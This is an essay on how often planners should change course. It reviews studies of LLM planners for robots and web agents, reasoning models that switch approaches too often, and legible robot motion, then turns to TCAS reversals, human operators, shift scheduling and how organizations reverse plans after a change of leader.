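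*Using Language Models as Closed-Loop High-Level Planners for Robotics Applications* (Wang, Karnik and colleagues, 2025) tested three models as planners for a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The four tasks included rules about order, such as putting the lemon in before the orange. Each model wrote a complete plan, and the arm carried out either two actions, half the task or the whole task before the model planned again. A failed action also triggered a new plan. Each combination of model and task had 50 trials.

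Replanning every two actions gave the highest completion rate in 10 of the 12 combinations, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the planners that replanned more often were also allowed more attempts. Giving the model its last plan and a record of which actions had worked made a much clearer difference, raising the completion rate in 21 of 24 comparisons, by 28 percentage points on average. Thirteen of these gains were significant.

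The published rates also show how the two choices interact. When the models could see their last plan, replanning every two actions instead of at the halfway point raised the completion rate in 10 of 12 combinations. When they couldn't, it did so in only six. The table gives four examples, with the rate for halfway replanning first and the rate for replanning every two actions second:

| Task and model | With the last plan | Without it |
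|---|---|---|
| Cubes, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54%, 78% | 42%, 18% |
| Cubes, Llama 4 Maverick | 66%, 31% | 26%, 0% |
| Household objects, GPT-4.1 mini | 69%, 89% | 50%, 81% |
| Fruit and other objects, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77%, 90% | 36%, 50% |

The first row fits the idea that frequent replanning works only if each plan builds on the last, but the other rows don't. Llama did worse with frequent replanning even when given its old plan, and GPT-4.1 mini did better even without its old plan.

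This benchmark also comes closest to measuring plan churn directly. Nothing in the scene moved unless the robot moved it, so a new plan that broke more rules than the old one was not a response to outside events. Wang and colleagues measured how often such changes occurred as a share of the times they could have. For Gemini with the household objects and halfway replanning, the rate was 28 per cent when the model was not given its last plan and 4 per cent when it was. Providing the last plan reduced such changes in 21 of the 24 comparisons.

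Seeing the old plan also made the models slower to correct mistakes. In 16 comparisons, a model that saw its last plan was less likely to fix a broken rule. When GPT-4.1 mini replanned every two actions in the cube task, it took 24 per cent of its chances to reduce the number of broken rules if it saw the old plan and 77 per cent if it didn't. Showing a model its old plan therefore works rather like hysteresis, since it keeps bad plans in place as well as good ones. Unlike a switching margin, it has no number that a designer can adjust.

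### Replanning after a failure

An agent may not know which pages and buttons a website has until it tries them. Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it. The agents divided each task into subgoals, and a model checked after each attempt whether the subgoal had been achieved. If several attempts failed, an agent could make one new plan, either continuing from its last success or starting again.

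With GPT-5 nano, the new plans were less like plans based on human annotations. The share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 61 to 56 per cent for plans in ordinary English, and from 68 to 59 per cent for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. Even so, the agent completed substantially more subgoals and tasks after replanning.

Aghzal and colleagues think the agents made more workable plans once they had explored the site. Resemblance to a human plan is a poor measure of quality if the human plan leaves out an obstacle the agent has just found. Part of the drop may also come from the instructions, which required an agent that kept its old plan to list only the remaining steps. Steps already completed could therefore count as missing. The share of missing steps rose from 2 to 15 per cent in the PDDL plans but hardly changed in the English plans.

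Success may also have risen because replanning gave the agent a second try. An agent that repeated its old plan might have recovered some of the same tasks. Better planning could help only to a limited extent, because the agent completed only 36 per cent of tasks even when it began with the human plan. About a third of its actions had no effect on the page. Gemini 2.5 Flash was worst at carrying out plans and gained very little from replanning.

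### Replacing the clock with a trigger

The web agent replanned when something went wrong, while most of the other agents replanned on a fixed schedule. A fixed schedule, like a dwell time, can leave the agent with a broken plan until the next review. Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of published robot planners replan either after every action or only when an action fails.

Replanning only after a failed action catches only some kinds of error. In the robot benchmark, a planner that in effect did this got all the objects to their places more often than one that never replanned, by an average of 22 percentage points, but it was no better at obeying the rules about order. If the arm puts the orange down before the lemon when the lemon should go first, the action itself succeeds, so it doesn't trigger replanning. The web agent's check on each subgoal can catch more kinds of error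 because it compares the result with what the plan was supposed to achieve. However, each check requires an extra call to a model, which can be wrong.

The small agent that Paglieri and colleagues trained had to learn when to replan. They instructed it to keep its plan unless the plan was outdated or needed changes. In one game, it stopped what it was doing to look for food when its health was low. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average gap between plans from 13 steps to 23, though the median rose only from 12 to 14.

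To see whether the agent replanned for good reasons, the researchers had GPT-5 mini read its games. By this count, the agent completed 20 per cent of its plans within 15 steps, up from 16 per cent before reinforcement learning. It replaced another 41 per cent for a good reason, such as a new threat, up from 35 per cent. The remaining 39 per cent may include plans that took longer than 15 steps, so they may not all be churn.

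The right amount of planning also changed as the agent learned. When the researchers penalized it for each token of planning, it planned less and its score barely changed. They suggest that a practised agent no longer needs to write its plan down. In another run, with a weaker penalty for departing from the original model, the agent planned only once, at the start of the game.

A designer could also combine several signs in a *staleness score*. Paglieri and colleagues point out that a plan goes out of date faster if it is very detailed, if the planner's picture of the world is inaccurate, or if the world changes quickly. A score might add one point for each step since the last plan and five for each unexpected observation, and trigger a new plan at ten points. Without surprises, the agent would replan every ten steps, but two surprises in a row would make it replan immediately.

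A surprise can also come from another agent's behavior. Suppose an agent plans to build a shelter because it believes its partner is fetching wood. If it sees the partner walk away from the trees, it should reconsider, even though none of its own actions has failed. If the partner was just walking around a rock, the trigger was a false alarm. To avoid dithering, the agent could also apply a switching margin to any plan it makes after a trigger. None of these four studies tested a staleness score or a trigger based on beliefs about a partner.

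These studies also did not test the frontier models of 2026. The newest models that acted as agents were GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025. Stronger models may need fewer written plans in easy settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the graph task the more it planned, and Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the task was too simple for planning to help. This result gives little guidance for jobs that last hours or days, where a plan has more time to go out of date.

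### Switching within one chain of reasoning

A model can also switch between plans before it acts. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they may drop one approach for another without finishing either. Yue Wang, Qiuzhi Liu and colleagues called this *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025). On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the models' wrong answers were on average 225 per cent longer than their right ones and contained 418 per cent more switches of approach. More than 70 per cent of the wrong answers included at least one approach that the researchers judged correct.

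Their measure of underthinking is the share of a wrong answer's tokens that come after the first correct approach. If a wrong answer is 8,000 tokens long and its first correct approach ends at token 2,000, the score is $1 - 2000/8000 = 0.75$. A model scores high when it finds a correct approach early and abandons it.

Wrong answers may contain more switches only because harder problems give a model more reason to try something else. To test whether switching itself causes wrong answers, the researchers made it less likely without retraining the model. A language model gives every possible next token a score and is more likely to choose tokens with higher scores. The researchers' method subtracts a penalty $\alpha$ from the scores of words that signal a new approach, such as "alternatively", during the first $\beta$ tokens of each approach. A penalty of 3 divides the odds of such a word by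 $e^3$, or about 20. The penalty ends after $\beta$ tokens, so the rule combines a switching cost with a dwell time.

On difficult mathematics and science questions, the penalty raised the accuracy of QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, by a few percentage points. The questions were the same with and without the penalty, so their difficulty can't explain the gain, and at least some of the switches must have been premature. But most of the wrong answers stayed wrong. The penalty also lasts for the same number of tokens whether the current approach is promising or hopeless.

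## What changed plans cost the people who work with machines

When a machine works beside a person, a change of plan can waste the person's effort as well as the machine's, because people predict what the machine will do next and prepare for it. By contrast, a reasoning model that drops one approach for another wastes only its own tokens.

Suppose a robot is bringing a part to a packer, who needs 40 seconds to clear a bench. The robot plans to go to bench 1, which would take 50 seconds, and then finds a route to bench 2 that takes 44. If it switches before the packer has started clearing, packing can begin after 44 seconds instead of 50. But if it finds the route 20 seconds later, bench 1 is 30 seconds away, bench 2 is 24 seconds away and the packer has half cleared bench 1. If the robot switches then, the packer has to start again on bench 2, and packing can begin only after 40 seconds instead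 of 30. A planner that counts only the robot's travel time would switch in both cases.

### Motion that people can read

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that help people anticipate a robot. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what someone who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if someone who doesn't know the goal can infer it from the first part of the movement. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

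A planner usually makes motion predictable by minimizing a cost such as path length. For legibility it needs a model of the observer. *Anticipatory Human-Robot Collaboration via Multi-Objective Trajectory Optimization* (2020) uses one from Dragan's work, in which a robot that has moved from $S$ to $Q$ along the path $\xi$ appears to be heading for goal $G$ with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{\exp\big(-C(\xi_{S\to Q}) - C^*(Q\to G)\big)}{\exp\big(-C^*(S\to G)\big)}.$$

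Here $C$ is the cost of the path so far and $C^*$ the cost of the cheapest path between two points. The legibility of a whole movement, as *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) defines it, is the average probability of the true goal $G^*$ over time, with weights $f(t)$ that favour the early part:

$$L(\xi) = \frac{\int_0^T P(G^* \mid \xi_{0\to t})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int_0^T f(t)\, dt}.$$

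The planner can then maximize $L(\xi) - \lambda C(\xi)$, where the second term discourages long detours.

For example, two cups stand 20 cm apart, 50 cm in front of a robot's hand and equally far from it. Let each 10 cm of path cost 1. The cost of the path so far is the same for both cups and cancels, so the observer's guess depends only on how much nearer the hand is to one cup than to the other. The table shows three ways of reaching for the right-hand cup:

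| Path | Probability of the right cup when the hand is 25 cm forward | Extra length |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 59% | 0 |
| Through a point 10 cm further right | 73% | 7% |
| Through a point 25 cm further right | 82% | 39% |

In this model, a wider swing always makes the goal clearer at that point, though never beyond 88 per cent. But when Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, limited how far a movement could depart from the expected one, they found that legibility improved within the limit, while movements beyond it confused people and made them less confident about the robot's goal. The formula includes only the two cups as possible targets, but a person who sees a very wide swing may start to suspect a third.

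*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports that predictable and legible motion improved performance in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and raised measures such as trust and comfort. Engineers are now building legibility into learned policies. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for needing hand-tuned weights and ignoring how ambiguous the scene is. With two cups two metres apart, for example, a straight reach would be clear enough.

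Legible motion could also make a later change of plan waste more of the packer's work. The sooner she recognizes the robot's destination, the more clearing she will have done by the time it turns toward a different one.

### Plans that people expect

*Explicable planning* applies a similar idea to whole plans. The planner needs a model of what the person believes about the robot, from which it computes the set $\Pi_H$ of plans that the person would consider best. A plan's *inexplicability score* is its distance from the nearest of these:

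$$IE(\pi) = \min_{\pi' \in \Pi_H} D(\pi, \pi').$$

$D$ can be a plan distance of the kind used in plan repair. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (2020), the robot picks the lowest-cost plan among those with the lowest score, so it will accept any extra cost to look normal. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (2016) seeks to minimize both the difference and the cost. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) points out that each further action can raise or lower the score. This complicates the search, since a planner can't discard a plan just because it begins oddly.

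An explicable plan may differ from the old plan. If the packer has seen a forklift block the way to bench 1, she expects the robot to go to bench 2, and keeping to the old plan would surprise her. If only the robot's sensors have detected the forklift, the same change looks like churn to her.

People may also spend time checking a robot they don't trust. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) includes this monitoring in the team's cost. Suppose the route a person expects costs 12, a shorter but surprising route costs 9, and watching the robot costs 5. The shorter route is better for the team if she leaves the robot alone, but its total cost rises to 14 if she feels she has to watch.

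### Approving a new plan every 30 seconds

In *The Impact of Human-Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle*, Cummings describes an experiment in which 31 people each supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for moving targets. A button lit up and a sound played when the software had a plan it predicted would perform at least 10 per cent better than the current one. The operator could accept the new plan, modify it or keep the old one. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The software could have offered a new plan about every ten seconds.

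Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) concluded in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning can overload operators and so worsen the whole system's performance. About 35 per cent of the participants said the planner frustrated them.

The more detailed figures are harder to interpret. Only nine of the 31 people reviewed plans when prompted, as instructed, and these nine performed better than the rest. They searched less area with prompts every 30 seconds than with prompts every 120 seconds, but an overall test found no significant effect of the interval. Cummings also had one operator accept every plan at once, usually within half a second. The area searched in those trials also rose with the interval, even though this operator did not deliberate. Some of the lost searching therefore came from how the vehicles used their time, since they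 searched only when they had no other task and frequent replanning gave them other tasks sooner.

The nine reviewers modified about a third of the plans. Reviewing was tiring, but at the two shorter intervals they searched significantly more area than the obedient operator. At 120 seconds the difference was not significant.

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people could set the interval between replanning prompts to anything from one second to six minutes, or turn the prompts off. They changed the interval in 62 per cent of trials, but its starting value still had a strong influence. The median interval over a session was 30 seconds when it started at 30 seconds, and 93 seconds when it started at 120. Sessions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results. *Assessing Operator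 Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere, Clare and Cummings, 2010) had recommended an adjustable interval, but these results show that it still needs a good default.

### When the change comes from the person

Replanning can help people if the machine is adapting to them. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), a robot inferred which task a person was heading for and replanned its own tasks to fit. The team performed better, and people rated the collaboration more highly. However, participants only chose the task, and the software moved their on-screen figure along a preset path, so the robot's changes couldn't disrupt a movement a participant was making.

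*I've Changed My Mind* (2025) studies robots working with people who switch goals without saying so, such as a cook who starts a salad and then reaches for chocolate. The robot keeps several explanations of the cook's past actions and checks which are plausible. This approach outperformed an earlier method across three types of human behaviour, in a kitchen with up to 30 recipes. The simulations used models of human behaviour instead of real people, though the researchers also used a physical robot.

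Changing a plan can cause problems even when people make the change themselves. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied people playing chess with an AI partner and found that play got worse after they changed who did which part of the work. Participants complained of "double thinking" because they had to consider both the position and who should handle it. The switches may not have caused the worse play, since people may switch when the position is already difficult.

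*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) let people edit the plans of a language-model assistant, take part in carrying them out, or both. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Neither editing the plans nor taking part in carrying them out significantly affected how much people said they trusted the assistant, but taking part did affect their ratings of performance and effort.

None of these experiments isolates the packer's problem. A direct test would let people prepare for one plan, then have the machine switch to an equally good one at different moments, and measure the time and errors that followed.

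### Two replanners in a corridor

If both sides replan, each side's new plan can make the other replan. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, by Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, analyzes two robots that meet head-on, each treating the other as an obstacle that will keep its present velocity.

Let $a$ and $b$ be the robots' sideways velocities in metres per second, measured in the same direction, and suppose they pass safely if $a - b$ is at least 0.4. Both would rather go straight. In the first version below, each robot makes the whole correction. In the second, each makes half of it:

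| Planning cycle | Whole correction: $a$, $b$ | Half correction: $a$, $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.2, −0.2 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0.2, −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.4, −0.4 | 0.2, −0.2 |

After two full corrections the difference is 0.8, twice what the robots need. Each then calculates that it could go straight if the other kept its new course. Both go straight, which puts them back on a collision course.

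Under the half rule, a robot takes the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid the collision by itself. The smallest sideways velocity it may choose is therefore

$$a' = \frac{a + b + 0.4}{2}.$$

The two corrections are equal and opposite, so $a + b$ stays at zero, the limit stays at 0.2, and going straight never becomes acceptable again. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that the method prevents both collisions and oscillation if each robot chooses the permitted velocity closest to its present one. The robots can also share the correction unequally. For example, a loaded robot might take a quarter of it and an empty one three quarters.

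A person in the corridor may not follow the rule. If she makes the whole correction each time while the robot makes half, the difference goes 0.6, 0.3, 0.45, 0.375 and settles at 0.4. In this example, the swings die out even though only the robot shares the correction.

Two pedestrians who keep blocking each other on a pavement do so for a different reason, as van den Berg and colleagues note. They step to the same side, so $a$ and $b$ are both 0.4 and the difference is still zero. Halving the steps wouldn't help. Robots that take the smallest correction normally choose compatible sides, but when they meet exactly head-on, both sides are equally good and they need another way to break the tie. If each pedestrian changed sides with probability one half at every attempt, they would need two attempts on average to get past each other.

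### Reversing an order to climb

Airliners break this tie by comparing identification numbers. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. According to a booklet by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, once one of two equipped aircraft chooses a direction, the other must choose the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher number reverses its choice.

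A later reversal is difficult because aircraft and pilots take time to respond. TCAS is designed on the assumption that a pilot begins to respond to the first instruction within five seconds and to later ones within 2.5. If it instructs a pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute 25 seconds before two aircraft are closest, then reverses the instruction with ten seconds left, the pilot's aircraft would still be about 160 feet above its original height at the closest point, compared with about 460 feet without the reversal. These estimates use the FAA's figures for acceleration and a descent of 2,500 feet per minute.

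*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, describes the limits on when TCAS may reverse its instructions. TCAS keeps its chosen direction as long as it predicts that this will resolve the conflict, even if the other direction now looks better. It may reverse only once per encounter, apart from the initial tie-break and encounters with several aircraft. The FAA also gives a practical reason to avoid instructions that reverse an aircraft's existing climb or descent: pilots ignored most of them, and controllers found the rest disruptive.

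Even so, version 7.0, whose standard dates from 1997, added reversals between two equipped aircraft, because the other aircraft may manoeuvre in a way that defeats the first instruction. Chludzinski (1999) describes tests of the new logic in about two million simulated encounters. But TCAS was still designed on the assumption that its own pilot would comply, so it could keep an instruction that worked only if the pilot followed it. In a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, pilots manoeuvred against their instructions. Zeitlin and colleagues say that a reversal might have prevented both outcomes.

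They estimated that this fault would cause one collision in Europe every four years. They based the estimate on two incidents at one airline, and their confidence interval for the incident rate is consistent with anything from about one collision a year to one every 30 years.

Version 7.1 of TCAS, approved in 2008, checks whether the pilot is complying. If the aircraft is moving the wrong way, TCAS uses the aircraft's actual motion in its prediction and becomes more likely to reverse the instruction. In simulations of the problem encounters, this reduced near collisions by 46 per cent overall but by only 24 per cent at the lowest altitudes, where less time remained. The change would slightly increase the risk if more than about 99 per cent of pilots complied, but recordings around Boston showed that most pilots did not respond promptly and correctly.

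Other machines could use the same trigger and change plans when the current one no longer works given what people are doing. The limit of one reversal is harder to transfer, because an encounter between aircraft lasts less than a minute and offers two directions, while a robot or software agent on a long job may have several good reasons to change its plan.

### Stable shifts at Gap

Shop workers also organize their time around plans that somebody else can change. Kesavan, Lambert and colleagues (2022) report a randomized trial at the clothing retailer Gap. Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* describes 28 stores in San Francisco and Chicago, 19 of which introduced five new practices. These included fixed start and end times, a core schedule of the same shifts each week, guaranteed minimum hours for some workers,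 and an app for swapping shifts.

Sales rose by 3.3 per cent and labour fell by 1.8 per cent, so productivity rose by 5.1 per cent. Equitable Growth attributes this to greater effort and less lateness. In the first results, Bauld (2018) reported that median sales rose by 7 per cent and productivity by 5 per cent. Equitable Growth's *Stable work hours for U.S. workers are a hidden source of profits* puts the extra revenue at \$2.9 million over 35 weeks, mostly from more visitors buying something and spending more per visit.

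Random assignment makes the results good evidence that the package worked at these stores, but not that stable schedules alone were responsible. Guaranteed hours might have made people work harder even if their shifts had kept changing. The swapping app also made schedules easier to change, though at the workers' request instead of the manager's.

A changed shift can disrupt childcare or a second job, whereas a robot that turns towards another bench usually wastes only some of its partner's preparation. The 5 per cent gain therefore can't be used to estimate what a steadier robot would save. The trial is more relevant to software that assigns people's shifts or delivery rounds, because changes to those schedules can disrupt their lives in the same way.

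## Leadership turnover and strategic reversal

Organizations often drop plans when they change leaders, as the corridor robot did whenever its day and night supervisors changed shifts. The cause was easy to identify in the robot's case because only the supervisor changed. In a company or a town, circumstances have often changed too, because boards tend to dismiss chief executives, and voters tend to remove mayors, after something has gone wrong. The new leader may then cancel a project the old one would have had to cancel anyway.

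### When failure comes first

Suppose 100 firms each have one large project, and 20 of the projects fail. Whoever is in charge, firms drop the failed projects within a year and keep the rest. Boards replace the chief executive at 10 of the 20 firms with failed projects and at 8 of the other 80. Of the 18 firms with a new chief executive, 10 drop their project, or 56 per cent. Of the 82 firms that keep their chief executive, 10 drop their project, or 12 per cent. New leaders seem more than four times as likely to reverse course, although in this example they have no influence on the decision.

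Researchers can avoid this problem by studying leaders who left for reasons unrelated to the project, such as death, illness or retirement. In the example, a fifth of these leaders' firms would have a failed project, the same share as elsewhere, so the false difference would disappear. For elections, researchers use a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares places where the ruling party narrowly lost with places where it narrowly won. If chance decides the closest races, the two groups should be alike in everything except the result.

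Both methods can show that the change of leader caused the reversal, but not whether the reversal was a mistake. The new leader may be abandoning a good plan or admitting a failure that the old leader was hiding. Telling these apart also requires knowing how the abandoned projects were performing.

### Selling a predecessor's mistakes

Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, studied divisions that firms had recently acquired. After a change of management, firms were more likely to sell an acquisition at a loss or to sell one that the press considered unprofitable. The increase was about the same after apparent retirements at 65 as after resignations, so it can't simply reflect boards dismissing failed managers. But Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, count only 10 acquisitions in the earlier study that firms sold after a change of chief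 executive.

Their own sample covers 5,420 chief executives who took office at 2,991 listed US firms between 1980 and 2009. Of these, 497 replaced someone who had died, fallen ill or retired. The table shows how likely firms were to sell assets or discontinue operations in a given year:

| Time since the new chief executive took over | All changes | After death, illness or retirement |
|---|---|---|
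| 1 year | 21.2% | 27% |
| 8 years | 13.7% | 13% |

Some of this decline could arise because chief executives who last eight years run different firms from those who leave early. But the decline also appears among chief executives who stayed more than six years. Their firms became 1.7 percentage points less likely to dispose of something with each of the first five years.

In the first three years of a leader's tenure, firms invested 6 to 8 percentage points less of their capital stock per year than they did later. The median rate across the sample was 24 per cent. Pan and colleagues estimate that this gap is about as large as the effect of a recession. The gap was 12.4 points after forced departures and 4.3 after promotions from inside the firm. Past failure may therefore add to the effect, but new leaders also cut investment when there was no such failure.

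The extra business units that new chief executives disposed of early in their tenure were ones their predecessors had established and that ranked in the bottom tenth for operating performance. By that measure, the new leaders were correcting mistakes. A chief executive who sells her own bad acquisition admits an error, so she may keep it long after its results justify selling. Her successor can sell it without the same damage to reputation.

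As the successor appoints more of the board, the firm invests more, and the stock market's reaction to its acquisitions worsens until it turns negative. He then leaves the next chief executive a new set of bad businesses to sell. In the published version of the study, Pan and colleagues (2016) attribute this cycle to managers who put their own interests ahead of the shareholders'.

The cycle might instead be efficient if new leaders have different skills and choose businesses to match. Pan and colleagues reply that the cycle is about as large at firms with a single line of business that promote an insider, whose skills should already suit the firm. But retirements, which make up about 400 of the 497 cases, are weaker evidence than deaths, because a chief executive who plans to retire may leave hard decisions to a successor, and the board may choose that successor to make them.

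The evidence on whether outsider CEOs reverse strategy more than insiders is also inconclusive, according to *The Impact of CEO Successor Origin on Corporate Divestiture Scale and Scope* (Chiu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016). Outsiders are conventionally expected to change more, but they may know too little about the firm to do so.

### New mayors and Brazilian schools

In Brazil, a new mayor can replace many people who do not set policy. About 60 per cent of municipal school headmasters are political appointees. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, used close mayoral elections to study changes of party, and found that a new party appointed new managers and ordinary employees across several public services. In *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, they found that the share of new municipal employees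 was 11 percentage points higher under a new party, and that the hiring took place within the first few months.

A change of party raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 for teachers, according to the 2018 version of the main study, by Akhtari and colleagues. A year after the election, pupils' test scores were lower by about 0.08 standard deviations in fourth grade and 0.05 in eighth, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022). These differences are roughly a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful educational reforms, such as smaller classes. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

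Akhtari and colleagues then tested other explanations. Scores did not fall at non-municipal schools in the same towns, which rules out a local slump or a rise in crime. Total municipal spending did not fall, and the share for education rose for a while. It also made no difference whether the winning party was to the left or the right of the loser. The harm therefore seems to come from the change of party itself rather than the direction of the new party's policies, which makes it a switching cost in the strict sense.

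The new principals had less experience and the new teachers had less education, but this explained only part of the fall in scores. Staff also reported less training and less collaboration. Leaver, Lemos and Scur repeated the analysis in *Understanding school management with public data* for schools that kept their principal after the election. They found no sign that test scores or management quality fell at these schools. This fits the idea that replacing principals caused the decline, though new mayors may have kept the principals at the schools that were easiest to run.

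### Half-built schools in Ghana

A public body can also abandon its projects without any change of party. Williams (2017), in *The Political Economy of Unfinished Development Projects*, compiled a database of more than 14,000 small projects in Ghana, such as schools and latrines. He estimates that one in three projects started by local governments is never completed, and that these projects take up nearly a fifth of all local government investment.

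Williams attributes the unfinished buildings to collective choices that are inconsistent over time, made by politicians who have too little money for every project and can't bind themselves to finish the ones they have begun. He found that two more obvious explanations, corruption and clientelism (the exchange of favours for political support), didn't fit the evidence.

Suppose a council has one member from each of three villages, and its yearly budget pays for half a school. In the first year it starts a school in village A. In the second, the members for B and C gain nothing from finishing it, so they vote to start one in B. In the third, the member for C wins A's vote for a school in C by promising to finish A's school later, a promise that will lose its appeal once C has what it wants. After three years the council has three shells and no school, although it could have opened one after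 two years. The members and their wishes stayed the same throughout. (Majority votes can even go round in circles.)

A study that measured only changes of party would miss this kind of reversal. It might also attribute abandoned shells to a new party when the old council would have abandoned them anyway.

### The case for going back and forth

Nickerson and Zenger (2002), in *Being Efficiently Fickle*, argued that a firm may do better by alternating between centralized and decentralized structures even when its circumstances are stable. The usual theory held that a firm should match its structure to its circumstances and keep it until they change. According to MBA Depot's *The Fit and the Pendulum*, Todd Zenger noticed that many large companies seemed to switch between the two structures irrationally.

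Their argument depends on two features of organizations. Formal structures come in a few distinct types, so a firm may be unable to choose the exact mixture of centralization and decentralization it wants. And the informal organization, meaning people's habits, loyalties and contacts, adjusts slowly after the formal structure changes. For several years after decentralizing, a firm can have independent divisions whose managers still know and help each other. When those contacts fade, the firm can centralize again to renew them.

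The corridor robot's relay did something similar when it held the robot near the midpoint with a motor that could only drive full left or full right. A simple model shows when this pays for a firm. Let $y$ describe the informal organization, from 0 (fully centralized habits) to 1 (fully decentralized). The formal structure pulls $y$ towards 0 or 1, and the gap shrinks at a rate of $1/T$ per year. The firm does best at $y = \tfrac12$ and otherwise loses $40(y-\tfrac12)^2$ million dollars a year. Each reorganization costs 4 million. If the firm changes structure every $\tau$ years, its average yearly cost, once the pattern has settled, is

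$$10 - \frac{20\,T}{\tau}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\tau}{2T}\right) + \frac{4}{\tau}.$$

The table gives this cost in millions for slow and fast informal adjustment:

| Years between reorganizations | Slow, $T = 5$ years | Fast, $T = 6$ months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Never | 10 | 10 |

When habits adjust slowly, reorganizing every four years removes 85 per cent of the cost of a fixed structure. Reorganizing every year is still better than never reorganizing, but most of the 4 million it costs is waste. If habits adjusted in less than about ten weeks ($T < 0.2$), alternating between structures would not be worth the cost at any frequency.

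Alternation does better with these numbers because the firm wants a point exactly halfway between the two structures and has no other way to reach it. A firm could instead try to do both at once, which management researchers call *ambidexterity*. For example, one division might improve existing products while another looks for new ones. *Sailing into the Wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) compared the two approaches using well-known cases from the research on each. The cases suggested that alternation may bring higher long-run performance, and that ambidexterity adds a marginal gain during each phase.

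### Telling useful alternation from waste

We can't tell from the number of reorganizations alone whether they were worthwhile, but the model also predicts how performance should change between them. With slow adjustment and a reorganization every four years, the informal organization passes its best point about 19 months after each one. Performance should therefore rise until then and fall until the next reorganization. There is no reason to expect this pattern if a firm reorganizes only because each new leader dislikes what the last one built.

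Researchers looking for this pattern would need the date of each reorganization, the firm's performance over many years, any changes in its market and leadership, and some record of the informal organization, such as who asks whom for help. Alternation that continues under one leader in a steady market would support Nickerson and Zenger's argument. If the alternation follows changes of leader, that would be only weak evidence against it, because a board might appoint a new leader just when a change is due.

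Leaders' unexpected deaths would allow a better test, since they can occur at any point in a phase. If the theory is right, a successor who reverses the structure soon after the last change should do harm, while one who reverses it many years later should help. If reversals only reflect leaders' tastes, the timing should make little difference.

No study described here carries out this test. Boumgarden and colleagues come closest, but they studied cases that were already prominent examples, which can't show how often alternation helps. The Brazilian scores date from one year after an election, too early to rule out a later benefit. However, the new mayors mostly replaced people rather than alternating between two structures, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect such a benefit.

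The investment cycle at US firms, in which a firm grows under one chief executive and cuts back under the next, is harder to classify. The market's reaction to acquisitions turns negative late in a tenure, which suggests that the growth phase goes on too long for the cycle to be a successful example of alternation. On this evidence, chief executives change direction too seldom while in office, and their successors correct for this.

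### Rules that make reversal harder

Organizations have their own versions of a switching margin and a dwell time. A *supermajority* rule is a margin counted in votes. Suppose support for a railway in a 100-seat assembly swings between 45 and 55 votes from one election to the next. If a simple majority can start or cancel the railway, the assembly reverses its decision at every swing. If cancelling takes 60 votes, the railway survives these swings. But it would also survive if its cost doubled and its support fell to 41 votes, because the rule counts objectors regardless of how good their reasons are.

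A *multi-year appropriation* sets aside money for several years at once. If the council in the three villages had been required to reserve the full cost of a school before starting it, B and C could not have diverted the second year's money. Williams reports that fiscal institutions can raise completion rates in Ghana by reducing the effects of unstable collective choices. But unless the rule allowed exceptions, the reserved money would still be spent on a village's school even if the families there had since moved away.

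On a *staggered board*, shareholders typically elect only a third of the directors each year, so a new majority needs two annual elections to take control. The delay can protect a long project from a brief shift in shareholder opinion, but it can also protect managers who have made a bad investment.

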